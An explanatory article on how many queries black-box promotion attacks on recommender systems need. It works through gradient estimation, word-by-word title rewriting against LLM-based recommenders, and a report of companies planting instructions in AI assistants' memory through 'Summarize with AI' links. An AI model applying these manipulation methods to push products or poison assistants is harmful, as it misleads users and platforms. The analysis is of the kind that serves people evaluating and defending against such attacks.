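# Query budgets in black-box promotion attacks on recommender systems

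## Promotion attacks and what a black-box attacker can see

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show each user from a catalogue too large to browse, such as an online shop's products or a video platform's clips. A promotion attack tries to make the recommender show a chosen item, the target item, to more users than it otherwise would. Researchers usually study these attacks in a black-box setting, where the attacker sees the outputs of the recommender under attack (the victim model) but not its parameters, code or full training data. The attacker learns by querying the model, which means giving it some input and looking at the recommendations that come back. Queries take time and may attract notice, so the number an attack needs is a rough measure of how practical it is.

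### How a recommender ranks items

In a hypothetical shop with 500 items and 1,000 customers, one customer, Ana, has bought a tent and a sleeping bag. When she opens the front page, the recommender gives each item she does not own a score that estimates how likely she is to want it. The camp stove scores 0.81, the headlamp 0.66, the reading lamp 0.40 and everything else lower. The recommender ranks the items by score and shows Ana only the top of the ranking. If the page has room for two items, her list is the stove and the headlamp. A top-k list holds the k items that a recommender ranks highest for a user.

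Much of a score comes from customers' behaviour. If customers who buy tents tend to buy stoves soon after, the stove scores well for Ana. TikTok's feed works similarly. The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, according to a European Commission statement quoted in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026).

A visually-aware recommender also uses an item's content, in the form of product photos. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues, 2021) attacks a design in which a ready-made image network turns each photo into a list of numbers, and the recommender learns how those numbers relate to users' tastes. The score of item $i$ for user $u$ is then $s_{u,i} = f(u, i, p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the item's photo.

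An LLM-based recommender uses a language model to read item text and user history. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, write its score as $\hat{y}_{u,i} = f_\theta(P_{u,i})$. The prompt $P_{u,i}$ contains the titles of the items in the user's history, the candidate item's title and, in some models, ID codes for the user and the item. For TALLRec, one of the four models they attacked, the prompt lists products that the user rated highly and asks whether the user would enjoy the candidate, yes or no. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2027) point out in *GuardAgent* that item text, which used to be a side signal in recommendation, has become the main input in LLM-based systems. Whoever writes a product's title therefore writes part of the input that the model uses to make its decision.

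### What an attacker can change

The seller of the reading lamp wants it to appear on Ana's page, and the most direct way to attempt this is to edit the listing. Platforms with very large catalogues rely on sellers to supply titles, descriptions and photos, and YouTube lets creators upload their own thumbnails. If the seller retitles the product "reading lamp for tent and bedside" and its score for Ana rises to 0.70, the lamp replaces the headlamp on her page. The same edit may lower the lamp's score for customers who never camp, because the recommender uses the same title for everyone.

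A seller could instead control fake user accounts. If enough of them buy tents and reading lamps together, a recommender that later learns from those purchases will associate the two. Researchers call this shilling, and it is the oldest and best-studied form of promotion attack. Cohen and colleagues note that it can be highly effective for items with little history, where a few false purchases have a large effect.

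An attacker can also tamper with one particular user's history. Adding a few novels to Ana's browsing record would make the reading lamp look like a better match for her. Yue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, call this profile pollution. It requires access to that person's activity log. Yue and colleagues make the large assumption that malware has provided this access, and they do not study the break-in itself. The attack also influences only one person at a time.

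The routes also differ in when they take effect. Editing a listing or one user's history is an inference-time attack: it changes the model's input, and the model itself stays as it was. Injecting fake accounts' behaviour is data poisoning, which works only after the platform retrains the recommender on data that include the false records. Yue and colleagues set out the two problems side by side. For profile pollution the attacker looks for items $z$ to append to a user's history $x$ so that the target's exposure $E_t$ is as high as possible:

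$$z^* = \arg\max_z E_t(f_b([x; z]))$$

Here $f_b$ is the victim model, and it is the same model before and after the attack. For data poisoning the attacker looks for a set of fake profiles $Z$ to mix with the genuine histories $X$:

$$Z^* = \arg\max_Z \sum_i E_t(f_b'(x^{(i)})), \quad \text{where } f_b' \text{ is the model retrained on } Z \cup X$$

Each choice of $Z$ leads to a different retrained model $f_b'$, so an attacker who wants to test a set of fake profiles directly has to wait for the platform to retrain.

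How well each route works depends on the recommender being attacked. Zhang and colleagues compared title edits with four fake-profile methods on RecFormer, a recommender that represents users and items through their text. Before the attacks, target items in Amazon sports goods data appeared in the top-50 lists of 0.289% of users. The fake-profile attacks left that figure almost unchanged, at between 0.283% and 0.299%, while one method of editing titles raised it to 1.074%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the priority such models give to text. The result is good evidence that fake purchases do little against a text-based model like RecFormer, but it is not evidence about recommenders that learn mainly from purchases.

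### What an attacker can see

An attacker needs to know whether each change helped. Suppose an edit raises the lamp's score for Ana from 0.40 to 0.55, still below the headlamp's 0.66. The attacker's grade of access determines what they learn from this edit.

| Access | What the attacker sees after the edit | Who would normally have it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The new score, and from the model's parameters which further changes would raise it | The platform's own engineers |
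| Scores visible | 0.55 in place of 0.40 | Users of a service that displays predicted ratings |
| Full ranking visible | The lamp in third place, as before | Users who can scroll through the entire ordering |
| Only a top-k list visible | The stove and the headlamp, as before | Any shopper |

Had the lamp started in 300th place, a full ranking would have shown it climbing, and the top-2 list would still have shown nothing.

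White-box access is mainly a research tool. Cohen and colleagues use it to find an upper bound on what an image attack could achieve, and they call it unrealistic in general. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) assumes that outsiders cannot learn a recommender's details because real systems often combine several models and change frequently.

Papers use the term "black-box" for attackers with quite different amounts of knowledge. The title-editing attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested need visible scores because they rely on changes in the model's numerical outputs. Cohen and colleagues built separate attacks for visible scores and visible rankings, and in both the attacker knows which public image network the recommender uses. The attacker in Yue and colleagues' work sees only a ranked list (100 items in their experiments) and has no training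 data, but usually knows the type of model. *IndirectAD* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the model but has part of its training data, because companies such as Amazon and Steam have made some of theirs public. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) also gives the attacker some interaction data, plus a few fake accounts and a limited number of queries that return recommendations without probabilities. A low query count means less when the attacker started with information that an outsider would struggle to get.

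An ordinary shopper has the weakest access, a top-k list for one account. An ordinary seller can see the same kind of list through their own shopper account, and can also edit their product's listing. Neither can see another shopper's recommendations. Cohen and colleagues get around this by creating a mock user whose history copies that of the intended audience, then observing what that user is recommended. To copy a specific person, the attacker must already know what that person has bought. A plausible history is easy to invent for a broad group such as campers, but the resulting list only approximates what real campers see.

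### Measuring promotion

Researchers report success mainly with two ratios. Exposure is the share of all users whose top-k list contains the target item:

$$\text{exposure}_i = \frac{\text{users with item } i \text{ in their top-}k \text{ list}}{\text{all users}}$$

The hit ratio, or HR@k, is the same kind of share taken over the users under attack, a group $G$ that each study defines for itself:

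$$\text{HR@}k = \frac{\text{users in } G \text{ with item } i \text{ in their top-}k \text{ list}}{\text{users in } G}$$

Yang and colleagues define $G$ as the set of real users who have not yet interacted with the target item. Other studies count user-item pairs, which allows several targets at once.

In the invented shop, 200 of the 1,000 customers already own the reading lamp. Before the attack, the lamp appears in the top-2 lists of 4 customers, none of them owners, and afterwards it appears in the lists of 20. Exposure rises from 0.4% to 2%, while HR@2 over the 800 customers without a lamp rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. If the seller cared only about a group of 50 campers, and 16 of the 20 lists belonged to them, HR@2 for that group would be 32%. These figures all describe the same outcome, so a hit ratio means little unless the reader knows which customers are in the denominator. The size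 of k also matters, because a place among 50 items is much easier to win than a place among two, and worth less.

In the example, the lamp's exposure rises fivefold, but 980 of 1,000 customers still don't see it on their page. Low starting exposure is normal. Every user has k places to fill, so the average exposure in a catalogue of N items is exactly k/N, which for this shop is 2/500, or 0.4%. No attack can change that average, because the lamp can gain a place only if another product loses one.

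In their main test on sports goods, Zhang and colleagues raised the average exposure of their target items on RecFormer from 0.282% to 1.547%, an increase of about five and a half times. Among 100,000 shoppers, an item would go from 282 top-50 lists to 1,547, and more than 98,000 shoppers would still not have it in their 50 recommendations. Whether the gain is worthwhile depends on the size of the platform. With 100 million users, the same change would put the item on about 1.3 million more lists, though often far down them.

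A third measure, the average predicted probability that a user would interact with the item, needs more caution because it can rise without the item entering any top-k list, as it did when Ana's score for the lamp went from 0.40 to 0.55. Zhang and colleagues reported this measure for three of the models they attacked because those models could not rank a whole catalogue.

### Who manipulates rankings, and why

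Attackers usually promote an item for money, since people see and buy highly ranked items more often. Apple has described bot networks that create fake accounts to manipulate App Store charts and generate false reviews. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that in 2025 the company rejected 1.1 billion fraudulent customer accounts at creation, blocked close to 195 million fraudulent ratings and reviews, and kept nearly 11,500 apps off its charts. Apple (2025) reports that in 2024 it removed 143 million ratings and reviews and took more than 7,400 apps off the charts. These are Apple's own counts of what it caught, so they show that people attempt this on an enormous scale but not how much gets through.

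Regulators have found similar practices in retail. In June 2025 the CMA, the UK's competition and consumer regulator, obtained commitments from Amazon to act against fake reviews and "catalogue abuse". In catalogue abuse, a seller lifts a product's star rating by attaching the reviews of a successful, unrelated product. Some sellers buy fake reviews from specialists. Singapore's competition regulator alleges that one provider supplied them to about 100 businesses, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026).

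AI assistants that recommend products have become targets too. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, all legitimate businesses, found over 60 days. The prompts were hidden in links, typically behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking such a link is meant to plant an instruction in the memory of the user's assistant, for example to treat the company as a trusted source. This resembles tampering with one shopper's history, and it needs no malware. Microsoft counted attempts, and their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

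Some suspected manipulation is political. In December 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over Romania's presidential election, partly because of concerns about "coordinated inauthentic manipulation" of the platform's recommender (The Diplomat, *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks*, 2024). The investigation was still under way in October 2026 (Cojocaru, *TikTok este anchetat de Comisia Europeană după documentele trimise de România*, 2026).

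The fraud that Apple and the CMA report relies on volume or on borrowed reviews. Neither describes anyone adjusting an attack step by step in response to the recommender's output. A query-based attack would let a seller test wording, photos or fake purchases against the recommender and keep whatever works, perhaps with far fewer accounts. It is still unclear how many queries a given amount of promotion takes, and whether a platform can raise that number enough to make an attack not worthwhile. Published query counts are hard to compare directly, because a query is a single look at a list in one study and an edit to a live listing in another.

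## What counts as a query and how much it reveals

In *AlignPoison* (2026), an attack on recommenders that generate item codes piece by piece, a query is an invented browsing history that the attacker sends to the platform's interface, which returns a ranked list. The false histories that the attacker later injects count against a separate budget. In *Visual Inception* (2026), which deals with shopping assistants that remember images, one kind of query returns a similarity score, and another reveals only whether the assistant retrieved the attacker's image. Cohen and colleagues count image uploads, but their total leaves out the requests they make before each step of one attack to check how 200 mock users rank the item.

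### A ledger with four columns

Such attacks are easier to compare when reads, edits, injected profiles and waits are counted separately. A read is one request that returns a recommendation list, a rank or a score. An edit is one change to the target item's text or image that the platform accepts and the recommender then uses. An injected profile is a fake account whose behaviour enters the platform's records. A wait is one retraining of the recommender that the attacker must wait for before seeing a result. A query budget, the maximum number of queries allowed, can apply to any of the four.

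Failed attempts also count as queries. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (2026), a mathematical paper on searching for the best value of an unknown function, likewise counts repeated queries and rejected trial points, but not the searcher's own calculations.

Suppose the seller of the reading lamp creates three mock campers, each of whom buys a tent and a sleeping bag, and reads their top-2 lists. The seller tries 12 titles for the lamp, reading all three lists after each, and then goes back to the best one. To promote the lamp further, the seller injects 20 profiles that buy tents and reading lamps together, waits for the shop to retrain, and reads the lists again. The seller then injects a second batch of 20.

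| Stage | Reads | Edits | Injected profiles | Waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create three mock campers and read their lists | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Try 12 titles | 36 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore the best title | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First batch of fake buyers | 3 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Second batch of fake buyers | 3 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 13 | 43 | 2 |

A researcher could report this as an attack with 45 queries, 13 queries or 2 queries. Reads, edits and waits also take very different amounts of time. If the shop takes a day to approve an edit and retrains once a week, the reads take minutes, the edits 13 days and the waits two weeks. Halving the edits would therefore save about a week, far more than halving the reads.

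A query count leaves out what an attacker has before the first query, which can matter more than the method. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) re-examined an attack that needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for an older method. The newer attack used four surrogate models, which the attacker holds and can query freely. When Suya and colleagues gave the older method the same surrogates, its average fell to 117 queries.

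### How much one response can reveal

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A response with $M$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 M$ bits, so a rank among $N$ items carries at most $\log_2 N$. In the invented shop of 500 items, the limits are:

| Response about the lamp | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| A score between 0 and 1, to two decimals | 101 | 6.7 bits |
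| A rank among 500 items | 500 | 9.0 bits |
| Presence in or absence from a top-k list | 2 | 1 bit |

For the clothing catalogue that Cohen and colleagues used, with 455,412 items, a rank could carry up to 18.8 bits. These are ceilings, and a response usually carries less, since many edits leave the rank as it was. If the lamp appears in a top-k list with probability $p$, the information in seeing whether it is there is

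$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Checking whether an item makes the recommendation list reveals one bit on average only when the item's probability of appearing is $p = 0.5$. For an item that makes the list one time in a hundred, the check reveals about 0.08 bits.

A limit on information per response implies a minimum number of queries. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, show that an attacker who wants to identify the right one of $K$ possibilities, with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, needs at least this many queries when each response carries $I$ bits:

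$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}$$

For 1,024 candidate titles, one-bit responses and a 10% error rate, the minimum is eight queries. A real search can take far more, because the seller is not free to ask the most useful question. If only one of the 1,024 titles gets the lamp into the list, each failed edit rules out one title, and the seller will need about 512 edits on average. The first response in that search provides about 0.01 bits of information.

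In experiments on image classifiers, attacks needed far more queries when the attacker saw less of the output. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) altered photos very slightly so that a classifier would give each one a wrong label chosen in advance. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the attacker could see scores for all labels, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and about 2.7 million with the top label alone, more than 230 times as many as with all the scores. Methods have since improved, but the gap remains large. Suya and colleagues report in their 2023 survey that with 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks that saw all the scores almost always succeeded.

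Searching with one-bit answers does not always take so many queries. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, proved that a searcher who learns only which of two points is better can converge at the same rate as one who sees noisy numerical values. A one-bit answer reveals more when it could go either way, as with "Is title A better than title B?", than when it is nearly always no, as with "Is the lamp in the top two?"

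In Cohen and colleagues' tests, attackers who could see the full ranking did almost as well as those who could see scores. On clothing data, the attack got the target item into the top 20 for 58% of user-item pairs with visible scores, 53% with visible ranks, and 23% with only the top 1% of the ranking visible. Surprisingly, on electronics data the attack with the partial view did better than the other two, at 50% against 27%. That attack also used two extra mock users, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of visibility.

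### The plateau outside the visible list

Ana's top-2 list stays the same whether a new title raises the reading lamp's score from 0.40 to 0.55 or lowers it to 0.20, so the seller cannot tell which title to build on. A region where edits don't change the list is called a plateau, and a method that works by small improvements gets no guidance there. The seller can only keep guessing titles, and if one in 200 would lift the lamp onto the list, finding one takes about 200 edits on average.

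Cohen and colleagues' results show that an item can rise far in the rankings without appearing in a top-k list. As a simple baseline for their main attack, they replaced each target item's photo with the photo of the most popular item in its category. The items rose thousands of places on average, but almost none reached the top of any user's list, so a seller watching a top-k list would have concluded that the new photo did nothing.

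Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) encountered the same problem in image search, where a shopper submits a photo and gets back similar products. The attack in their paper, *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, slightly alters the submitted photo so that a chosen group of products comes back in the order the attacker wants. Its score is the share of product pairs in that order minus the share in the wrong order, which averages 0 for an unaltered photo and is 1 for a perfect result. If an alteration pushes the whole group off the visible list, every similar alteration also gets the worst score, −1, and the attack can no longer estimate in which direction to change the photo.

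In one test with groups of 25 products, the attack's average score was 0.259 when the entire ranking was visible, 0.136 when 50 products were visible and 0.027 when only 25 were. Part of this fall comes from how the attack is scored, because products that drop out of view count against it.

The plateau is worst for obscure items, whose sellers have the most to gain. An item just below the visible list can enter it after a small change, while an item in 300th place needs a large improvement before the seller sees any effect. Attackers therefore try to start where they already get a response. Ilyas and colleagues began with an image that already had the label they wanted, then blended in the original photo while keeping that label among those the classifier returned. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) started from images that fooled their own surrogate models, which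 cut the average number of queries by more than 75% on two sets of small images.

Cohen and colleagues add a purchase to a mock user's history so that the target item appears near the top of that user's list. The seller of the lamp could do the same with a mock shopper who buys bedside tables. This would require fewer blind edits but more profiles and reads, and a title that improves the lamp's position for that shopper may not improve it for campers. *AlignPoison* discards any invented history whose list lacks the item it is looking for, after already using a read to check that list.

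### Why larger search spaces cost more

Once there is a response to follow, the attacker can measure which changes help. Suppose the shop displays scores, and the seller can adjust the brightness and the warmth of the lamp's photo. The score starts at 0.40. Raising brightness by 0.1 gives 0.41, and raising warmth by 0.1 instead gives 0.43. The slopes are therefore 0.1 and 0.3, which means that both changes help and warmth helps three times as much. This is the method of finite differences:

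$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + \delta e_i) - f(x)}{\delta}$$

Here $f$ is the score, $x$ is the current photo, $e_i$ changes only property $i$, and $\delta$ is the size of the change. With $d$ properties, the attacker needs $d+1$ evaluations, one at the starting point and one for each property. The slopes change when the photo does, so each step needs a new set. A more accurate version tests each property in both directions and needs $2d$ evaluations. Ilyas and colleagues put the number of queries for one set of slopes at 536,406 when the properties are all the pixel values in a 299-by-299 colour image. Against a recommender, each evaluation would be an edit followed by a read.

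Random-direction estimators reduce the cost of a step by changing all the properties at once. The attacker picks a random direction $u_i$, tries a small move $\sigma$ along it and the same move backwards, and repeats this for $m$ directions:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[f(x+\sigma u_i) - f(x-\sigma u_i)\right]u_i$$

This takes $2m$ evaluations however large $d$ is. Natural evolution strategies (NES) draws the entries of $u_i$ from a normal distribution, while simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) sets each entry to +1 or −1 at random. Zhou and colleagues used 50 samples per step with both methods.

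An estimate from a single direction can be wrong. If the seller makes the photo 0.1 brighter and 0.1 cooler, the score is 0.38, and the opposite change gives 0.42. The formula turns these scores into slopes of −0.2 for brightness and 0.2 for warmth, but the brightness slope should be positive. In a second direction, making the photo brighter and warmer by the same amount gives 0.44 and the opposite change gives 0.36, so the formula estimates both slopes at 0.4. Averaging the two estimates gives the correct slopes, 0.1 for brightness and 0.3 for warmth. This took four evaluations for two properties, more than finite differences needed. The method saves evaluations when there are thousands of properties and the attacker needs only a rough direction.

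A rough direction is often enough. When $\sigma$ is small, each pair of trials contributes approximately $(g \cdot u_i)u_i$, where $g$ is the vector of true slopes. The dot product of this contribution with $g$ is $(g \cdot u_i)^2$, which is never negative, so a small enough step along the estimate should not lower the score. Even the misleading first estimate raises the score over a small step, because the gain from warmth outweighs the loss from brightness.

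For the same number of trials, a larger search space still makes the estimate rougher. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true slopes is typically about $\sqrt{m/(m+d)}$, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. With 25 pairs of trials, it is about 0.56 for 55 properties but only about 0.01 for the pixels of that 299-by-299 image. To keep the same accuracy, an attacker needs to increase the number of directions in proportion to $d$. *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (2019) finds that random-direction estimates are less accurate than a close relative of finite differences for the same number of samples. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) show in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* that such estimates meet the conditions for steady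 progress only with a certain probability at each step.

Attackers can get more from the same number of queries by searching a smaller space. When Zhou and colleagues restricted their alterations of product photos to 3,072 adjustable numbers, the NES attack's average result with 1,000 queries rose from 0.192 to 0.283. Theory gives less guidance about how far this approach can reduce the number of queries needed. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* proves that, for a broad class of smooth and non-smooth bowl-shaped functions of $d$ variables, the number of evaluations any deterministic method needs in the worst case grows almost as fast as $d^2$. This is not a minimum for promotion attacks, because a seller who only wants to get onto a page does not need the best possible photo.

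Titles are difficult for a different reason: a seller cannot adjust a word by a small amount, as they can a pixel's brightness. Twenty alternatives for each of six words give 64 million possible titles, with no gradient between them to follow.

### Query minimisation as a goal

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats black-box and white-box attacks as two ends of a scale, with the number of queries in between. An attacker with unlimited queries could learn a classifier's answer to every input. The interesting problem is how to succeed with few, and Suya, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers*, made this an explicit goal. Their attacker wants to alter a spam email $x^A$ so that a filter accepts it:

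$$\min Q(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) \ne f(x^A), \quad c(x, x^A) \le C$$

In Suya and colleagues' attack on an email filter, each query returns a label and a confidence score. The attacker can change the email only up to a set limit. No formula gives the number of queries, so the researchers reduce it indirectly, by using all the earlier answers to choose each new query.

Their method, Bayesian optimisation, builds a statistical model that predicts the filter's confidence for untried emails and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The attacker next queries an email that looks promising or whose prediction is very uncertain, then uses the answer to update the model. A random strategy does not use failed queries to choose later ones.

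Suya and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with random search on three filters, using 55 numerical features of each email. When the allowed change was small, Bayesian optimisation needed about a tenth as many queries. In one case, with a neural network filter, it needed 16 queries, while random search needed more than 400. The experiments were preliminary, and the researchers warn that Bayesian optimisation usually gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. Its success with 55 features is therefore weak evidence that it would work on photos with thousands of pixels. It also relied on confidence scores, which most shoppers never see.

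### Averages and curves

The averages in the 2017 experiments include failures. Suya and colleagues stopped Bayesian optimisation after 50 queries and counted each failure as 500, the limit for random search. Bayesian optimisation averaged 16 queries, so at most about 3% of its attempts can have failed. Random search's average of over 400 is harder to interpret, because many of those searches probably reached the limit and nobody knows how many queries they would have needed without it.

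Zhou and colleagues report an average over fully successful trials only. In 1,000 trials on small pictures of clothing, the attack had a budget of 1,000 queries per trial to put five products into a chosen order. It succeeded fully in 106 trials, which took 226.4 queries on average. If each of the other 894 trials used its whole budget, the attack made about 8,660 queries for every full success.

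On a second, harder set of product photos, only 66 trials succeeded fully, but those averaged fewer queries, at 213.6. On the same assumption, the attack actually used about 14,400 queries per success. An average over successes can fall as an attack gets worse, because the difficult cases fail and are no longer counted. A researcher could also lower the average by giving up sooner, since with a limit of 50 queries, no success can take more than 50.

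Some of the 894 trials still had a partial effect. Under the same settings, the attack put about 70% of product pairs in the desired order on average, compared with 50% for an unaltered photo. A count of full successes leaves this out, much as a count of first places would leave out an item that climbed from 300th to 10th.

A curve of effect against budget avoids these problems, since it includes every trial at every budget. Zhou and colleagues ran their attack with five limits, this time with the entire ranking visible:

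| Queries allowed | Random search | NES |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.233 | 0.309 |
| 500 | 0.291 | 0.380 |
| 1,000 | 0.309 | 0.416 |
| 5,000 | 0.318 | 0.431 |
| 10,000 | 0.320 | 0.438 |

NES achieved as much with 100 queries as random search did with 1,000. Both methods then improved more slowly. The first 100 queries brought NES to 0.309, and the next 9,900 added only 0.129. A platform deciding how many queries to allow needs to know that most of the effect arrives this early, which a single average would have hidden.

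The choice of horizontal axis can change which attack looks better. In their 2023 survey, Suya and colleagues compared two attacks that run on surrogate models. One was slightly worse after 100 rounds of computation but did better when both had the same running time, because its rounds were nearly twice as fast. Promotion attacks have the same problem with reads and edits. A method that checks 200 mock users after every change might look wasteful when plotted against reads but excellent when plotted against edits, so a study needs to plot results against each quantity its attack uses heavily.

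## Rewriting an item's text by trial and error

A seller who cannot test all 64 million versions of a six-word title can change one word at a time and keep only the changes that raise the score. Researchers first developed this kind of search to fool text classifiers. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used four existing versions of it to attack LLM-based recommenders, and the query counts of these attacks are the natural baseline for later work. Yang and colleagues still include the same four among the attacks they use to test their detector.

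### Changing one word at a time

Suppose the shop displays predicted scores, and the seller's lamp, titled "Foldable bedside reading lamp", scores 0.40 for Ana. The seller removes each word of the title in turn to find which ones lower the score.

| Title tested | Score for Ana |
|---|---|
| Foldable bedside reading lamp | 0.40 |
| bedside reading lamp | 0.37 |
| Foldable reading lamp | 0.48 |
| Foldable bedside lamp | 0.45 |
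| Foldable bedside reading | 0.30 |

Removing "bedside" helps most, so the seller replaces that word first. The replacements "bedroom", "night" and "bunk" score 0.42, 0.51 and 0.54, and the seller keeps "bunk". The seller then tries replacing "reading" with "study", "book" and "learning", which score 0.50, 0.52 and 0.47. All are below 0.54, so "reading" stays. The search has taken 11 queries: one for the original title, four for the removals and six for the replacements.

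In general, the number of queries is

$$Q \approx 1 + n + e\,c$$

where $n$ is the number of words in the title, $e$ is the number of words the attacker tries to replace, and $c$ is the average number of candidates queried for each of them. Working through all six words of a title with 20 candidates each takes about 127 queries, compared with 64 million for an exhaustive search. The saving has a price, because the seller will miss any pair of changes that helps only when made together. The ranking step also saves queries only if the attacker stops early. An attacker who ends up trying every word has paid $n$ queries just to choose the order.

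The four attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested differ mainly in how they generate candidates. DeepWordBug makes typos, such as swapping two letters, and PuncAttack inserts punctuation into words. TextFooler looks for up to 50 words with similar meanings for each word in the title. BertAttack uses a language model to suggest up to 48 words that would fit the context. Both word-level methods discard suggestions that change the title's meaning too much. The attacker can run these checks on their own computer, so a rejected word need not use a query.

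Character-level methods need fewer queries because $c$ is smaller. DeepWordBug needs only a few typos per word, and human readers see little difference between one typo and another. Synonyms differ from each other far more, so a word-level attacker has a reason to test many of them.

In Zhang and colleagues' toy data, a small edit to one title succeeded against the victim model, the text-based RecFormer.

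| Attack | Title | Users with the toy in their top-50 list |
|---|---|---|
| None | Little People Surprise Sounds Fun Park | 1.11% |
| DeepWordBug | Little ePople Surprise Sounds Fun Park | 7.01% |
| PuncAttack | Little P-eople Surprise Sounds Fun Park | 4.96% |
| TextFooler | Little Inhabitants Surprise Sounds Fun Park | 7.02% |
| BertAttack | Little joe Surprise Sounds Fun Park | 3.26% |

All four attacks changed the same word. If "People" came first in the ranking, DeepWordBug may have needed only about ten queries here: seven to score the original title and rank its six words, and a few for the typos.

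Misspelling the brand name probably works, even though it doesn't make the toy more appealing to shoppers, because a language model breaks an unfamiliar spelling into different fragments, which shifts the title's numerical representation. Most shifts will be useless or harmful, but the attacker keeps the one that happens to bring the toy closer to more users' histories.

### Queries and gains on RecFormer

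Zhang and colleagues used Amazon datasets of sports goods, beauty products and toys, each with 11,924 to 18,357 items. They chose 10% of the items at random as targets. The table gives the average rise in exposure on the pre-trained version of RecFormer, relative to the starting level, and the average number of queries per target item. The figure in brackets is the rise divided by the number of queries, in percentage points per query.

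| Attack | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 427% for 38.6 (11.1) | 365% for 47.0 (7.8) | 264% for 33.4 (7.9) |
| PuncAttack | 303% for 52.6 (5.8) | 261% for 72.7 (3.6) | 183% for 41.3 (4.4) |
| TextFooler | 448% for 87.5 (5.1) | 520% for 104.1 (5.0) | 409% for 84.1 (4.9) |
| BertAttack | 386% for 141.7 (2.7) | 490% for 208.8 (2.3) | 216% for 120.3 (1.8) |

On the sports data, DeepWordBug raised the number of users who had the average target item in their top-50 lists from about 100 to about 530, out of 35,598. Feedback from queries mattered, since using ChatGPT to rewrite titles without queries raised exposure on the same data by only 3.9%.

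DeepWordBug gained the most per query on all three datasets, and BertAttack gained the least. TextFooler had the largest total gain on all three, so a seller who can make more queries might still prefer it. The benefit of the extra queries depends on the catalogue. On sports goods, TextFooler used 49 more queries than DeepWordBug and gained another 21 percentage points, or 0.4 per extra query. On beauty products, it used 57 more and gained another 155 points, or 2.7 per extra query. BertAttack used more queries than TextFooler and gained less on all three datasets, although it changed slightly fewer words and its titles stayed closer in meaning to the originals.

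The cost formula fits this pattern. Zhang and colleagues report the average number of words changed, which on sports goods was 4.3 for DeepWordBug, 2.9 for PuncAttack, 3.4 for TextFooler and 2.8 for BertAttack. The number of words tried must be at least that large and at most the length of the title. If a typical title has ten words, which is an assumption, the query counts imply roughly these numbers of candidates for each word tried:

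| Attack | If the attacker tried every word | If every word tried was also changed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 3 | 6 |
| PuncAttack | 4 | 14 |
| TextFooler | 8 | 23 |
| BertAttack | 13 | 47 |

The order is the same in both columns. BertAttack uses many queries because it tests many candidates per word, even though it changes the fewest words.

The truth is probably nearer the left-hand column because of the stopping rule. On RecFormer, a search ended early only if exposure rose by at least five percentage points. The largest average rise on sports goods was 1.27 points, so no more than about a quarter of the searches can have reached the goal. The rest ended only when there were no words left to try. The published averages therefore mostly measure how many queries it takes to work through a title. A seller content with a smaller gain could stop sooner, but working out how much sooner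 would require a curve of exposure against queries.

### Other models, fine-tuning and popular items

For P5 and TALLRec, Zhang and colleagues could report only the average predicted probability of an interaction, not exposure. The appendix to their paper gives these average query counts, shown here as the range over the three Amazon datasets:

| Attack | P5 | TALLRec | RecFormer, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
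| DeepWordBug | 28–47 | 22–31 | 34–49 |
| PuncAttack | 31–52 | 23–30 | 41–73 |
| TextFooler | 65–112 | 46–61 | 87–116 |
| BertAttack | 80–147 | 67–70 | 117–215 |

The gains varied widely. On beauty products, BertAttack raised P5's average prediction from 8.2% to 29.6%. On sports goods, the average started at 35.1%, and no attack raised it above 42.8%. TextFooler raised TALLRec's predictions from 5.7% to 17.2% on beauty products and from 55.5% to 71.0% on toys.

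The search on TALLRec stopped once the predicted probability had risen by 0.15, while on P5 it had to rise by 0.30. A lower target ends more searches early, so the threshold may explain much of the difference in query counts. TALLRec's low counts therefore do not show that it is easier to manipulate.

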